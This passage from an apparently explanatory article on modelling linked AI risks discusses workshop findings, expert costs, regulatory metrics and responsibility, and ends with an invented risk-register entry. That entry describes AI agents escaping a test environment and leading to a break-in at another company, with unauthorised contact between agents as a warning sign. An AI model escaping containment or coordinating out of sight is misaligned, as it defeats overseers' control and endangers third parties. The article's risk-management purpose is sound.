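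The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. If two models estimate very different losses but both rank the same safeguard first, a company can still act on that ranking.

The workshop paper covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, but not job losses or algorithmic bias. The modellers have therefore focused on much the same dangers as the AI companies' frameworks. A model limited to those dangers would not have shown a link between a Dutch benefit rule and family breakdown, even if it handled the links between cyberattacks and weapons well.

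### The costs of looking for links

Looking for links between risks takes time from experts who understand both a field such as biology and how AI is changing it, and according to the workshop paper, there are few of them. Some researchers use language models in place of experts. This saves experts' time, but it is circular because an AI system then helps to estimate the dangers of AI.

Many of the probabilities are guesses. In the example of two 10% risks, one expert might think the first raises the chance of the second to 20%, and another might say 50%. The chance of both is then 2% or 5%, and there may be no data to show who is right.

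Results can also be hard to turn into duties. A regulator cannot easily enforce a finding that "reviewers gradually trust the AI too much". Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. A regulator could set limits for each. Some of these figures would help attackers, so the researchers propose giving the details to an auditor and publishing only summaries.

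Responsibility also becomes less clear, because linked risks usually have different owners. Some workshop participants thought AI developers should build the basic risk models and independent experts should challenge them. This would assign the analysis, but it would not determine who must act if a developer's training run could disturb a power company's grid.

A sceptic could also say that the main difficulty is acting on links once they are found. NERC described the link between faults on power lines and data centre controls in January 2025, but a larger disconnection followed 18 months later. Senior Dutch officials received a lawyer's warning in 2017 and did not act on it. Better analysis would have helped in either case only if it had also given someone the duty and the power to act.

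### Adding links to a register

An organisation can use a list to check whether it has missed a whole kind of risk, then apply the other methods to the most important entries. It could ask the owner of each of the 24 risks to name the three others that their risk would make much more likely. That gives 72 links to consider, instead of the 552 possible when each direction counts separately. Experts could then trace pathways for the few links that seem most dangerous.

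Common-cause analysis suits systems that the organisation cannot do without. STPA takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions that could lead to harm, such as launching a model, giving an agent new permissions or restarting a test.

The results can go back into the register. In this invented entry for an AI company, the first two rows are what a register normally contains, and the link-based methods supply the rest:

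| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | AI agents leave a test environment. |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Could lead to | A break-in at another company |
| Shares a cause with | Failures in every other test that uses the same software service |
| Decision to control | Restarting tests after an incident |
| Condition for restarting | The heads of research and security both approve, and someone has tested the repaired environment. |
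| Reason to stop and review | Any unauthorised contact between agents |

This keeps the advantages of a list, because the entry still has one owner and each rule is specific enough to check.

The entry would also need regular revision. Workshop participants generally wanted risk models updated whenever the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. An AI company that reviewed this entry only once a year could be relying on a test environment designed for models several generations older.
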